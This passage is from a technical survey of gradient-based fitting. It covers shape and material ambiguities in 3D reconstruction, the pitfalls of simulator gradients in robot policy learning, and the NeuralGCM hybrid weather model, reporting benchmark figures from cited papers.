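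On one such benchmark, Stanford-ORB, Neural-PBIR scored 28.90 decibels for new viewpoints under the original light and 26.07 under new light, so its squared error almost doubled. Baking may not explain the whole difference, because relighting is also a harder task. The full method of Ling and colleagues suppresses baking but still scored 2.4 decibels lower under new light.

Their method uses a diffusion model, a network trained on many images, to predict the material at each pixel. Where the network predicts nearly the same material for two pixels, a penalty discourages the recovered materials from differing. A shadow across a red cube is then unlikely to be recovered as darker paint. The predictions aren't used as targets, so the cube's overall colour can still adjust to match the photographs. Under new light on Stanford-ORB, a plain Mitsuba fit scored 25.62, the network's predicted materials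 alone scored 26.06, the method's fit without the penalty scored 26.11, and its fit with the penalty scored 27.22.

The ambiguity of scale also let gradient descent reduce the penalty by darkening all materials and brightening the lights. Ling and colleagues therefore compared logarithms of reflectance, which makes any common factor cancel.

Another remedy is to control the light. *GLOW* (2025) uses a lamp that moves with the camera, so shadows shift from photograph to photograph while the paint stays the same. On real rooms with measured reflectance, it was significantly more accurate than methods that relied on natural light. *Diffusion Posterior Illumination for Ambiguity-aware Inverse Rendering* (2023) tests how much the recovered reflectance varies when the illumination changes. This test doesn't require the true reflectance, but a method could pass it by making the same error under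 every illumination.

### False shapes behind correct images

Colours that depend on the viewing direction can also hide a wrong shape. In *NeRF++*, Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) forced the density of a NeRF to form a plain sphere and trained its colours on 50 images of a bulldozer. Each point on the sphere could show every camera the colour that camera had recorded. The model reproduced the training images very well but failed from new viewpoints.

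An ordinary NeRF usually avoids this. A false shape needs colours that change rapidly with viewing direction, and the designers made such colours hard to learn by feeding the direction into the network late and in coarse form. When Zhang and colleagues treated direction like position, the score for viewpoints beyond the training cameras fell from 28.41 to 21.65 in one scene. The restriction reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. According to *VDN-NeRF* (2023), the ambiguity exists whenever the colour function is flexible enough. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) found errors in NeRF's geometry, especially on shiny surfaces.

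Transparency can also lead to a wrong reconstruction, because a grey pixel of brightness 0.5 can come from one opaque grey Gaussian or from a half-transparent white one in front of a black one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Photometric Ambiguity for Accurate Gaussian-Splatting Surface Reconstruction*, point out that the image loss constrains only the blended colour. They penalize the variance of the colours along each ray, which is 0 for the single grey Gaussian and 0.25 for the white and black pair.

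*2D Gaussian Splatting for Geometrically Accurate Radiance Fields* (2024) reports how far the recovered surfaces are from structured-light scans of 15 real objects in DTU, a standard benchmark.

The method's name refers to its flat Gaussians, which are discs instead of ellipsoids.

| Method | Geometry error (mm) | Match with training photographs (PSNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gaussian splatting | 1.96 | 35.76 |
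| SuGaR, which pulls Gaussians towards surfaces | 1.33 | 34.57 |
| Flat Gaussians | 0.80 | 34.52 |

NeRF matched the photographs best but had the worst geometry, with an error of 1.49. NeuS, which builds a definite surface into the same kind of fog model, had an error of 0.84. The flat Gaussians also needed two penalties, one that pulls the discs on a ray together and one that aligns them with the surrounding surface. In a shorter training run, removing the alignment penalty raised the error from 0.83 to 1.24. Later methods are more accurate. *PCAsplat* (2026) reports an error of 0.519 mm on DTU, against 0.662 for the best Gaussian-based method it was compared with.

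Reconstructed scenes can contain floaters, which are small clouds wrongly placed in mid-air. A floater close to one camera can make the rendered image match that camera's photograph better while staying out of view of the other cameras. Warburg, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Nerfbusters*, note that floaters are common in casual recordings but rare in benchmarks, because benchmarks often take their test views from the same camera path as the training views. They recorded a second path for testing, which exposes the floaters. Kerbl and colleagues periodically make all Gaussians nearly transparent, so that only those needed to reproduce the images become opaque again.

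### More views and measured depth

Additional viewpoints rule out many false shapes. Mildenhall and colleagues scored 31.01 on new views with 100 images per scene and 27.78 with 25. The effect on geometry can be much larger. *Sparse2DGS* (2025) lists an error of 4.00 for NeuS on DTU with only three photographs per scene, nearly five times its error with the full set in the earlier comparison. COLMAP, classical software that matches points across photographs and triangulates them, had an error of 1.52 with the same photographs.

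Depth measurements help when photographs are scarce. *Depth-supervised NeRF* (2021) shows that a NeRF trained on few views can reproduce them accurately even when its geometry is very wrong. The software that works out the camera positions also produces a sparse set of 3D points, so using their depths takes little extra work. Adding these depths to the loss gave more plausible shapes and made training two to three times as fast.

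Improving either depth or images can still make the other less accurate. *PLS-GS* (2026) ties Gaussians to surfaces measured by lidar, a laser scanner. A weak tie raised the image score from 24.93 to 25.11, while a tie 100 times as strong lowered it to 23.90, even though the geometry kept getting more precise. *GARD-GS* (2026) starts with Gaussians built directly from a dense scan, but reports that fitting them to colours alone still tends to pull their depth away from the measured surface.

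### Networks that predict geometry directly

Newer networks make a single prediction instead of fitting each scene. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) credits DUSt3R with introducing this approach. DUSt3R takes two photographs from unknown cameras and predicts a 3D point for every pixel. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger network with minimal built-in 3D structure. It accepts up to hundreds of photographs and predicts the cameras, depth maps and 3D points in less than a second. It often outperforms methods that optimize each scene's geometry.

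The networks learn to predict cameras, depths and 3D points from training data that label these quantities. A renderer has to infer them from colours, which causes its ambiguities. But the networks lack the renderer's built-in consistency. A pixel's depth and camera determine its 3D point, yet VGGT predicts all three, and they need not agree exactly. Depth Anything 3, another recent network, predicts a depth and a ray for each pixel, which together determine the point.

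Learned predictions of materials show a similar weakness. *InvRGB+L* (2025) compared its physics-based fit with RGB↔X, a diffusion model that estimates reflectance from single images. The diffusion model's estimates changed noticeably between video frames, while the fitted reflectance stayed consistent. Using those estimates as a prior still improved the fit by reducing confusion between shadows and paint.

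When there are few photographs, the two approaches also handle missing information differently. *G²SR* (2026) fits Gaussians with explicit geometry and discards any that don't match across views, so it leaves uncertain regions empty, where an end-to-end network would fill them with invented structure. But with three photographs per scene, it covered 85.8 percent of the image area on one dataset and 73.1 percent on another, while most of the learned methods covered more than 94 percent. Its image scores were also 4 to 6 decibels below those of the best learned method.

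Engineered geometry also remains useful alongside the networks. *Advances in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction and View Synthesis* (2025) describes how to recover a camera's focal length from predicted points by projecting them back into the image and minimizing the mismatch. Long recordings need more help. *MERG3R* (2026) notes that the memory and computation of many of these networks grow with the square of the number of images, so ten times as many images require about a hundred times as much of both. For routes of a kilometre or more, *FFVO* (2026) splits the video into segments, predicts the camera's movement in each, and joins the segments with conventional optimization.

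In *Refin3R* (2026), a network predicts a depth for every pixel, and classical triangulation supplies more accurate depths for some pixels. Additional trained networks then use the triangulated points to correct the dense prediction.

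## Physics simulators in robot learning

A physics simulator computes how a scene changes over time in small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. Roboticists use simulators to train controllers before trying them on a real machine, and to estimate masses or friction coefficients from recorded motion. Training adjusts the controller, usually a neural network called the policy, in the first case and the physical properties in the second. The laws of mechanics stay fixed in both.

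### What one step computes

Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, describe a simulator for walking robots. Its state s contains the robot's joint positions and velocities. At every step the policy chooses an action a, such as a set of motor torques, and the simulator solves

M q̈ = Jᵀf + c + τ

for the joint accelerations q̈. M describes how the robot's mass is distributed, f contains outside forces such as the push of the ground, and Jᵀ converts them into torques at the joints. The term c covers forces that arise from rotation, and τ contains the torques from motors or muscles. The simulator uses the accelerations to update the velocities, and the new velocities to update the positions.

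The whole step is a function, s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t), so a backward sweep can go through it:

∂L/∂s_t = ∂L/∂s_(t+1) · ∂F/∂s_t

∂L/∂a_t = ∂L/∂s_(t+1) · ∂F/∂a_t

Suppose a simulator models a 2-kilogram puck on frictionless ice in steps of 0.01 seconds. One extra newton of force during the first step moves the puck 5 millimetres farther by the end of the hundredth step. A single backward pass through the simulation computes how much extra force at each of the 100 steps would change the puck's final position.

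Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, has to estimate the same figures from outcomes. It adds random noise w with standard deviation σ to the actions and averages

(1/σ²) · (L(a + w) − L(a)) · w

over many runs. This is a form of the policy gradient from the section on discrete choice. Researchers call it a zeroth-order gradient and the simulator's own a first-order gradient; "sampled gradient" and "simulator gradient" are easier to remember.

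The sampled gradient gets noisier as the number of actions grows. Suppose a robot has 152 muscles and the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to each muscle's action. An estimate of each slope from a single run then has a standard deviation of about 12, and reducing that to 0.1 requires averaging about 15,000 runs. The simulator gradient is exact after one run because the loss in this example is linear.

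### Chaos over many steps

Over many steps, the simulator gradient contains a product of matrices, one per step. This product can grow very fast, even when the state is a single number x that follows the rule x → 4x(1 − x). The derivative of one step is 4 − 8x, so starting from 0.3, the first four derivatives are 1.6, −2.72, −0.30 and −3.95. Some factors shrink the product, but for almost every starting value its magnitude roughly doubles per step on average, reaching about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps.

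That derivative is correct, but it only describes the effect of changing the starting value by less than about 10⁻¹⁵. If the starting value varies randomly within even a small range, the average result after 50 steps is about 0.5, wherever the range lies. The gradient of the average is therefore practically zero, while the individual gradients are around 10¹⁵ in size. Averaging N of them divides their scatter only by √N, so reducing it to 1 would take about 10³⁰ runs.

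In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same behaviour in Ant, a four-legged robot simulated in the physics engine Brax. They varied the policy's weights along one direction and plotted the loss. The curve was smooth over a few steps but became jagged over many. Averaging over the policy's random choices smoothed it again, but the variance of the simulator gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

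How much the gradients grow depends on the policy as well as the robot. The eigenvalues of each step matrix measure how strongly it stretches certain directions. With ordinary random starting weights, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the gradients exploded. When Metz and colleagues multiplied the same weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradients did not explode. But a policy with such small weights hardly reacts to what the robot is doing, and training can make it unstable again.

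They then tried to train Ant to walk over 400 steps. The full gradient never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search for good settings. Limiting the gradient's size didn't help either. Cutting the chain of matrices at regular intervals worked only for a narrow range of interval lengths. With shorter intervals the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, and with longer ones it learned nothing. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that uses sampled gradients, easily beat all these attempts.

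A gradient can also become unreliable without exploding. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a chain of masses and springs and computed the same gradient in double and single precision. The two pointed in nearly the same direction for the first 40 steps. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, then fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. The loss differed by only about two parts in 10,000, and the gradient's size did not show the error. Rounding errors in the simulated motion caused nearly all of the difference. Many simulators run in single precision on graphics cards, so this limit matters in practice, although the number of steps before it appears will vary.

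### Gradients at contacts

Chaos makes simulator gradients too large, but contact can make them zero. Suppose a ball clears a wall if its speed is at least 10 metres per second, and the thrower aims for 9.9 with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. About 15.9 percent of the throws succeed. Aiming for 9.91 raises this to 18.4 percent, so the average outcome depends on the aim. But as with the earlier braking threshold, the simulator gradient is zero for almost every throw, so averaging over many throws also gives zero. The sampled gradient is calculated by comparing the outcomes of different throws. Faster throws succeed more often, so it points towards a higher speed.

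*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analysed such cases in terms of bias and variance. When the outcome jumps instead of changing continuously, the sampled gradient is still correct on average, but the simulator gradient is not.

Rounding off the jump solves this problem in theory but not necessarily in practice. If the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a speed range of 0.001 metres per second, the gradient is 1,000 inside that range and zero outside it. About one throw in 400 lands inside. The average over infinitely many throws is the correct value, 2.4. In a batch of 100 throws, the estimate is 10 if one throw lands inside, but there is a 78 percent chance that none does. The estimate is then exactly zero, and it looks reliable because the gradient is the same for every throw. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

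They compared the two gradients on small tasks:

| Task | Simulator gradient | Sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball past a wall | got stuck where the outcome is flat | found the best throw |
| Hit a pivoting bar with a ball | moved to a throw that misses the bar | stayed in the safe region |
| Push one block with another, soft contact | better | worse |
| The same with contact 100 times as stiff | worse | better |
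| Move a block by friction | faster at first, then failed when the block slid off | succeeded |
| Return tennis balls with a paddle | still missed many balls | succeeded |

The block-pushing task shows that the simulator gradient can fail even without a jump. A stiff contact has steep slopes, which increase the variance of the simulator gradient. The variance of the sampled gradient has an upper bound that grows with the number of steps and actions but doesn't depend on the slopes. Changing a single number in the contact model can therefore change which gradient is better.

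### Short horizons with a learned value function

Xu and colleagues took an already trained policy for a humanoid, ran the backward sweep through 1,000 steps and found a gradient larger than 10⁶. Their method, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), cuts the simulation into windows of 32 steps. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow after a given state. The policy then maximizes

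r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h V(s_h)

where r is the reward at each step, h is the length of the window, V is the critic's estimate, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The backward sweep covers only one window, and the critic replaces the chaotic future with a smooth function.

On a humanoid lower body with 152 muscles, SHAC reached PPO's final reward in about 35 minutes, more than 17 times as fast as PPO, and used 382 times fewer simulation steps. Without its critic, SHAC optimized the policy for only the next 32 steps and failed to learn a reasonable gait. Metz and colleagues also used no critic when they tried to shorten the chain, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results, though the simulators and their contact models differed as well.

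The best window length depends on the task. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) found that SHAC trained Ant best with windows of about 28 steps, roughly one stride cycle. The paper also proves a bound on the gradient's error that grows exponentially with window length if the dynamics are steep. Its method, AHAC, adjusts the window during training to avoid stiff contacts.

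Across five walking and hopping tasks, AHAC earned 40 percent more reward than PPO. On Ant, it still earned more when PPO received 100 times as many simulation steps. On the humanoid with 152 muscles, AHAC earned 64 percent more than PPO, and SHAC earned 44 percent more. Xu and colleagues had reported twice the reward of the best reinforcement learning method on a similar task, so the size of the advantage depends on the set-up and on how well the competing method is tuned and trained.

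Some of the gradient may be unnecessary. A policy's action changes the next state, which the policy observes and reacts to, so the full gradient also runs through every later observation. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) reports that removing this path, a one-line change to SHAC's code, gave comparable results on tasks with few observed quantities.

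*Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) points out that cutting the chain at stiff contacts discards information about how an action affects the motion after a contact, which a robot may need in order to learn to use contacts well.

### Mixing the two gradients

Instead of choosing one gradient, a training program can combine them:

g = α·g₁ + (1 − α)·g₀

Suh and colleagues combined the simulator gradient g₁ and the sampled gradient g₀ into the mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀. If the two estimates are independent, the mixture's variance is lowest when α is the variance of g₀ divided by the sum of both variances. But in the ball example, when every simulator gradient in a batch is zero, their variance is also zero, so this formula sets α to 1 and removes the sampled gradient, which is the only useful one. Suh and colleagues therefore lowered α whenever the two gradients differed by more than a chosen tolerance.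 On the tennis task, training with this mixture was slightly faster than training with the sampled gradient alone.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* and confirmed that empirical bias occurs. However, they needed tolerances from 0.005 to 100 million for different tasks, so the method requires a lot of tuning. Their alternative compares the variation in outcomes to the variation in gradients. Very different outcomes with nearly identical gradients suggest a hidden jump, so the program then uses only the sampled gradient. One setting worked for all the small tasks.

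Onoda and colleagues also tested whether such jumps are the main problem for standard simulated robots. They made the contacts 10 times as stiff for Ant and 50 times as stiff for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Simulator gradients alone performed poorly on both, and sampled gradients alone did better on Hopper. The best method on both robots mixed the two kinds of gradient according to their variance, separately for each time step and motor, without testing for jumps. Suh and colleagues' tolerance rule did no better than plain mixing by variance. Variance was therefore the main obstacle on these benchmarks, and empirical bias seemed to matter little.

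### Softer contacts and altered physics

Most remedies also soften the contacts, which changes the simulated physics. In the simulator by Xu and colleagues, the ground acts like a spring with a damper. When a foot sinks to depth d, the ground pushes back with a force of about k·d, where k is the stiffness. A 1-kilogram block resting on a spring with k = 1,000 newtons per metre sinks by 1 centimetre. With k = 100,000 it sinks by only 0.1 millimetres, but the simulation then needs time steps about a tenth as long to remain stable, so the gradient over one second of motion contains about ten times as many factors.

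Soft friction has a less obvious effect. Real friction can hold a block still on a slope. The simulator instead uses a friction force of

min(k_t·v, μN)

where v is the sliding speed, N the force pressing the surfaces together, μ the friction coefficient and k_t the friction stiffness. At zero speed this force is zero, so the block has to slide for friction to act. With k_t = 100, a 1-kilogram block on a 10-degree slope creeps downhill at 1.7 centimetres per second. Raising μ doesn't stop it, because μ sets only the upper limit of the force.

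The softening also determines which physical constraints the simulator still guarantees. The simulator describes the robot by its joint positions, so the limbs stay attached whatever the policy does. But it models joint limits as springs, so a strong enough muscle can bend a knee past its limit. *Bundled Contact Gradients* warns that overly soft contacts distort the forces between foot and ground, which a policy needs to get right before it can work on a real robot. To avoid this, it makes the contacts stiffer and averages the gradients over small random changes.

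Hard contacts avoid these distortions. They satisfy the condition

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

so two objects push each other only if they touch. This has the same form as the KKT conditions of an optimization layer, and the simulator Nimble differentiates it in a similar way. The gradient is exact as long as no contact begins or ends, but it gives little help in finding new contacts. A robot hand that misses a cup gets no gradient towards it from the contact force.

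A designer can also simulate one kind of contact and differentiate another, much as a straight-through gradient does for a discrete choice. Shu and colleagues describe several systems that do this:

| System | Simulated contact | Source of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dojo | nearly hard | a softer version of the same step |
| Contacts From Distance | MuJoCo's contact model, unchanged | a modified contact model |
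| Song and colleagues' method for walking robots | a full simulator without gradients | a model of the robot as one rigid body |

*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) introduced Contacts From Distance, a method that supplies gradients even when objects aren't touching. The simulator also shortens its time steps automatically where contacts are stiff, because fixed steps can give wrong gradients there.

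These methods leave the simulated physics unchanged but lose the usual guarantee that gradient descent converges. Shu and colleagues point out that the substitute gradient may not be the gradient of any loss, so the standard convergence proofs don't apply.

Policies trained with these substitutes have worked on real robots. In 2024, Georgiev and colleagues still described using policies from differentiable simulators on real machines as a challenge. Since then, Song and colleagues have transferred a policy trained with their one-body gradient to a real four-legged robot. Schwarke and colleagues did so with a single softened simulator, short windows and a critic, without further training on the robot. *DiffContact* (2026) uses a gradient that guides the robot towards new contacts, and demonstrates trotting, pacing and walking on a real robot without a prescribed gait. A successful transfer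 shows that the policy tolerates the simulator's errors on that task, but the simulated contact forces may still be wrong.

Popular simulators offer gradients for only part of what they simulate. According to Shu and colleagues, the 2025 engine Newton provides gradients for some of its solvers but not for the MuJoCo Warp solver. Genesis provides them for a method that treats materials as moving particles.

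### Fitted masses and friction coefficients

A simulator's parameters represent physical quantities, such as mass, that anyone can measure with a scale or a force gauge. Engineers fit them by simulating a recorded motion and adjusting the parameters until the simulation matches the recording. Whether the fitted values agree with direct measurements depends first on whether the recorded motion contains enough information to determine them.

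A block that slides to a stop covers a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its initial speed, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration of gravity. The formula doesn't include the block's mass, so the mass can't be inferred from any number of such recordings. If someone pushes the block with a known force F, its acceleration is F/m − μg, where m is the mass. Rounding g to 10, a push of 10 newtons gives 3 metres per second squared for a mass of 2 kilograms with μ = 0.2, and also for 2.5 kilograms with μ = 0.1. A second push of 20 newtons distinguishes the two cases, with accelerations of 8 and 7. Recovering mass and friction therefore depends on the choice of experiments as well as on the gradient.

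Shu and colleagues add that a single fitted value doesn't show how uncertain it is. The simulator's derivatives can help estimate the uncertainty, but this also requires extra computation and a model of the measurement noise.

Errors in the simulator can also distort parameters that the data would otherwise determine. Many simulators stop their solver after a few iterations to save time. Shu and colleagues used such a solver to fit the spring stiffnesses of a chain of 16 masses to a target position from a fully converged simulation. Because the solver stopped early, even the true stiffnesses didn't reproduce the target exactly. With four iterations per time step, the exact gradient of the unfinished computation reduced the loss to 0.2 percent of its initial value, while a gradient that assumed the solver had converged reduced it only to 46 percent.

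The exact gradient therefore matched the target much better, but partly by adjusting the stiffnesses to compensate for the solver's error. The same thing happened in the power-grid forecasts, where training adjusted the predicted demand to make up for the scheduler's false assumption. An engineer who wants the true stiffness should let the solver converge. With 16 or more iterations, the two gradients gave nearly the same result for this target.

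Soft contacts can bias a fit in the same way. If a real block rests on a slope and the simulated one creeps down it, adjusting the friction coefficient can't correct the mismatch, and training may change the mass or the slope instead. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) says it is unclear how the simplified contact models affect gradient quality or how well the simulated behaviour carries over to the real world.

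Researchers have nevertheless fitted simulators to many real recordings. Shu and colleagues list work that estimates elasticity and friction from captured motion, and a garment's density and stiffness from video of a person wearing it. PhysDreamer instead fits material properties to video from a generative model, so the values describe the generated motion and may not match the real object.

*Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) estimates contact parameters from a few real recordings, uses them to generate a large set of varied simulated motions, and trains a neural simulator on those motions. On real data, the neural simulator outperformed Brax and was comparable to MuJoCo. That test measures how well the simulator predicts motion, so errors in two parameters could cancel out and go undetected. Weighing the object or measuring its friction separately would test the parameters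 directly.

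## A weather model with a learned component

People can write down all the equations of motion for a robot simulator but not for a weather model, because clouds and gusts are smaller than the cells of its grid. Conventional weather and climate models, called general circulation models, solve the equations of air motion on the grid and add hand-tuned formulas for whatever happens inside a cell. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) replaced those formulas with a neural network, trained it through the solver, and called the resulting model NeuralGCM.

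### Solver and network

NeuralGCM divides the atmosphere into columns 0.7 to 2.8 degrees wide (about 80 to 310 kilometres at the equator), each with 32 layers. It tracks the wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. Together these form the state X, which changes at the rate

dX/dt = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

The solver, Φ, uses fixed, human-written equations to compute how pressure differences, gravity and the Earth's rotation move the air, and how the wind carries heat and water from column to column. The network, Ψ, computes the combined effect of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale turbulence. It handles each column separately, with the same weights everywhere. Its inputs include the column's state, how that state varies horizontally, the incoming sunlight and the sea surface temperature. The model adds the two rates of change, so if the solver computes warming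 of 0.3 degrees an hour for a layer and the network computes cooling of 0.1 degrees an hour, the layer warms by 0.2 degrees an hour.

At the coarsest resolution, the solver advances in 12-minute steps, and the network updates its contribution once an hour. Two other networks make small corrections when the program converts weather data to the solver's layers and back.

### Training through simulated forecasts

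The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model makes a forecast from a past state, the loss compares the forecast with the weather that followed, and the backward sweep passes through every step of the solver and network. Training for the coarsest model began with 12-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to 72 hours, or 360 solver steps. Kochkov and colleagues found this gradual lengthening critical, because early in training the model is neither accurate nor stable over several days. Short forecasts also limit how far gradients can explode in a chaotic system.

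If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm in both places. Kochkov and colleagues therefore removed fine detail from the comparison at longer lead times, and added loss terms that reward a realistic amount of detail and penalize persistent errors. Training on squared error alone would have improved the accuracy score by several percent, but the simulated weather would have become less realistic over time.

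A second version, NeuralGCM-ENS, uses random inputs to produce many possible forecasts. During training it makes two forecasts at a time, and the loss is their average error minus half the difference between them. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, two forecasts of 18 give a loss of 2, while forecasts of 18 and 22 give a loss of 0. Training therefore does not push the model to make all its forecasts alike.

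### Why separately trained networks became unstable

In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network on its own and then inserted it into an existing model. They could not directly observe what the network should output, so they usually took training targets from computationally demanding high-resolution simulations, and the network inherited the errors of those simulations. Once the network was coupled to the model, the hybrid often became unstable or drifted to an unrealistic climate.

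In a simplified example, suppose the solver alone would make a small temperature error grow by 10 percent per step, while the real small-scale processes would remove 20 percent of the error present at the start of each step, so that it shrinks overall. A separately trained network is trained only on states without such errors, so its training data hardly determine how it responds to one. If it removes 5 percent instead of 20, the error grows by 5 percent per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. In joint training, the forecast contains the model's own errors, so the loss penalizes this growth.

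An earlier version of the paper, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), reports a test that nearly isolates this effect. The same model trained only on forecasts of up to 12 hours was less accurate and much less stable, with errors rising sharply after 13 days. When trained on one-hour forecasts, which contain a single network update, it became unstable within a few days.

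Separate training sometimes works. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes a conventional climate model that uses a neural network for deep convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms. The paper compares the model's rainfall with observations from 2001 to 2014.

### Forecast skill

Kochkov and colleagues tested NeuralGCM on 732 starting times in 2020, a year excluded from training. They compared it with ECMWF's physics-based models and two fully learned models, GraphCast and Pangu. For the first one to three days, NeuralGCM at 0.7 degrees and GraphCast were the most accurate, although GraphCast's grid was almost three times as fine. Over 15 days, NeuralGCM-ENS had smaller errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables and lead times, but ECMWF's ensemble was better at the very start of the forecast.

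The solver seems to make the forecasts more physically consistent. Away from the equator, the force from pressure differences nearly balances the effect of the Earth's rotation on the wind. NeuralGCM reproduced this balance better than GraphCast, whose error grew during the forecast, and slightly worse than ECMWF's model. NeuralGCM's forecasts were also sharper than those of the two learned models, but blurrier than ECMWF's.

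The 2023 version of the paper compares NeuralGCM with a variant that lacks the solver. With its built-in physics, the full model was more accurate, but it needed about as many years of training data as the variant. The comparison is biased in the solver's favour, because the variant's network handles columns separately and is therefore badly suited to learning how the wind carries things between them.

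Fully learned models have continued to improve. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of WeatherNext, whose cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. National weather services also use AI forecasts. India's weather service launched an AI monsoon model in May 2026, as Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. NeuralGCM had reproduced the seasonal pattern of the Indian monsoon winds in its simulation of the year 2020.

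### Training on measured rain

ERA5 is partly the output of a weather model, and its rainfall data are often wrong. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, therefore trained a new version on satellite measurements of rain as well as on ERA5. Joint training makes this possible because the loss can use any quantity the whole model predicts.

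At 2.8-degree resolution, the new version predicted rain better than ECMWF's ensemble on all 15 forecast days by most measures. The result was the same when the forecasts were compared with a second rainfall dataset that neither model had trained on. For other variables, it was worse than ECMWF's ensemble. In long simulations, its average rainfall was off by 0.45 millimetres a day, compared with 0.74 for 37 runs of conventional climate models. It also correctly placed the daily peak of rain over land in the late afternoon and evening, whereas conventional models often place it around noon.

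The satellite rain and ERA5's humidity contradicted each other, so the model could not match both. Yuval and colleagues divided the scaling factor for humidity in the loss by 100, arguing that ERA5's humidity is inaccurate. The model's humidity is therefore less tightly constrained by any data and can shift to let the model's rain match the satellite rain.

### Runs that fail after months or years

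Climate simulations run the same model for years. Kochkov and colleagues supplied the historical sea temperatures and sea ice, and the model computed only the atmosphere. In a one-year run it produced 83 tropical cyclones, against 86 in ERA5. A conventional model with a far finer grid produced 40 when its output was reduced to the same resolution. Of the 40-year runs, 22 finished, and all of them followed the observed warming and had smaller temperature errors than the 22 conventional simulations used for comparison. But another 15 runs became unstable and were left out of the results.

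| Version | Simulation | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1.4 degrees | 2 years | 35 of 37 |
| Original, 2.8 degrees | 40 years | 22 of 37 |
| Original, sea 1 degree warmer | 34 years | 6 of 8 |
| Original, sea 2 degrees warmer | 34 years | 6 of 8 |
| Original, sea 4 degrees warmer | 34 years | 4 of 8 |
| Rain version, 2.8 degrees | 20 years | 37 of 37 |
| Rain version, 2.8 degrees | 22 years | 731 of 732 |

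In one failed run, the temperatures looked realistic on day 388. A day later, an unrealistic local disturbance appeared in the southern Indian Ocean, and by day 392 it had spread through the whole ocean. The training loss is computed on forecasts of a few days, so it is unlikely to penalize a fault that first appears after a year.

The rain version improved partly because Yuval and colleagues trained about 50 to 100 models and selected one that was reliably stable. They expect that finding another would take tens of attempts. They trained some of the models to test improvements along the way, so the count isn't a pure failure rate. Developers of separately trained hybrids also commonly test around a hundred candidates. Joint training has produced much better hybrids, but developers still can't prove in advance that a hybrid will be stable and have to check by running it.

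### Conservation of air, water and energy

The division into columns guarantees that only the solver moves air, heat and water sideways. The solver also computes the height of each pressure level from temperature and moisture, so its internal state always satisfies the balance between pressure and the weight of the air above. But the final conversion step adds separate learned corrections to height and temperature, so the published forecast can violate this balance slightly.

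The total mass of air is less reliably conserved. The amount of air in a column determines its surface pressure, and in the original model the network could not change that pressure directly. Yuval and colleagues let their network do so because it made long runs more stable, but this also allows it to add or remove air. To keep the total mass constant, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) held the global average surface pressure fixed in the rain version, in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) describes the same fix for the original model.

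The network can add water to a column or remove it without a visible source or sink. The original model treats the net amount removed as precipitation minus evaporation, and only this difference can be identified. If the network removes 5 millimetres in a day, this could mean 5 of rain and no evaporation, or 8 of rain and 3 of evaporation. The budget closes by definition, so it can't reveal an error. The global total isn't constrained to stay steady either. Kochkov and colleagues saw no drift in two-year runs, whereas the atmosphere in an earlier hybrid had dried out rapidly. The network could also push cloud water slightly below zero, which is physically impossible.

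In the rain version, a separate small network predicts precipitation, with a final step that rules out negative values, and the model calculates evaporation from the water budget. A variant instead predicts evaporation and calculates precipitation from the budget, which can produce negative rain. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes a later correction. If a column gains 4 millimetres of water and the network predicts only 3 millimetres of evaporation, rain would have to be −1 millimetre, so the model sets rain to zero and raises evaporation to 4 millimetres.

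NeuralGCM has no comparable safeguard for energy. When one gram of water vapour condenses in a kilogram of air, the air warms by about 2.5 degrees. Conventional formulas build in this link, but NeuralGCM's network predicts the drying and the warming as separate outputs, so it can learn the link from data but can also violate it.

### What the learned tendencies stand for

The network's output is meant to represent the rate of change caused by processes too small for the grid. Some of it looks right. The 2023 version shows the network heating the air near the ground by day and cooling it at night, warming the upper atmosphere where convection may be releasing heat, and slowing the wind near the surface as friction would. But the network gives only one total for each variable, so nobody can separate the effects of radiation from those of convection.

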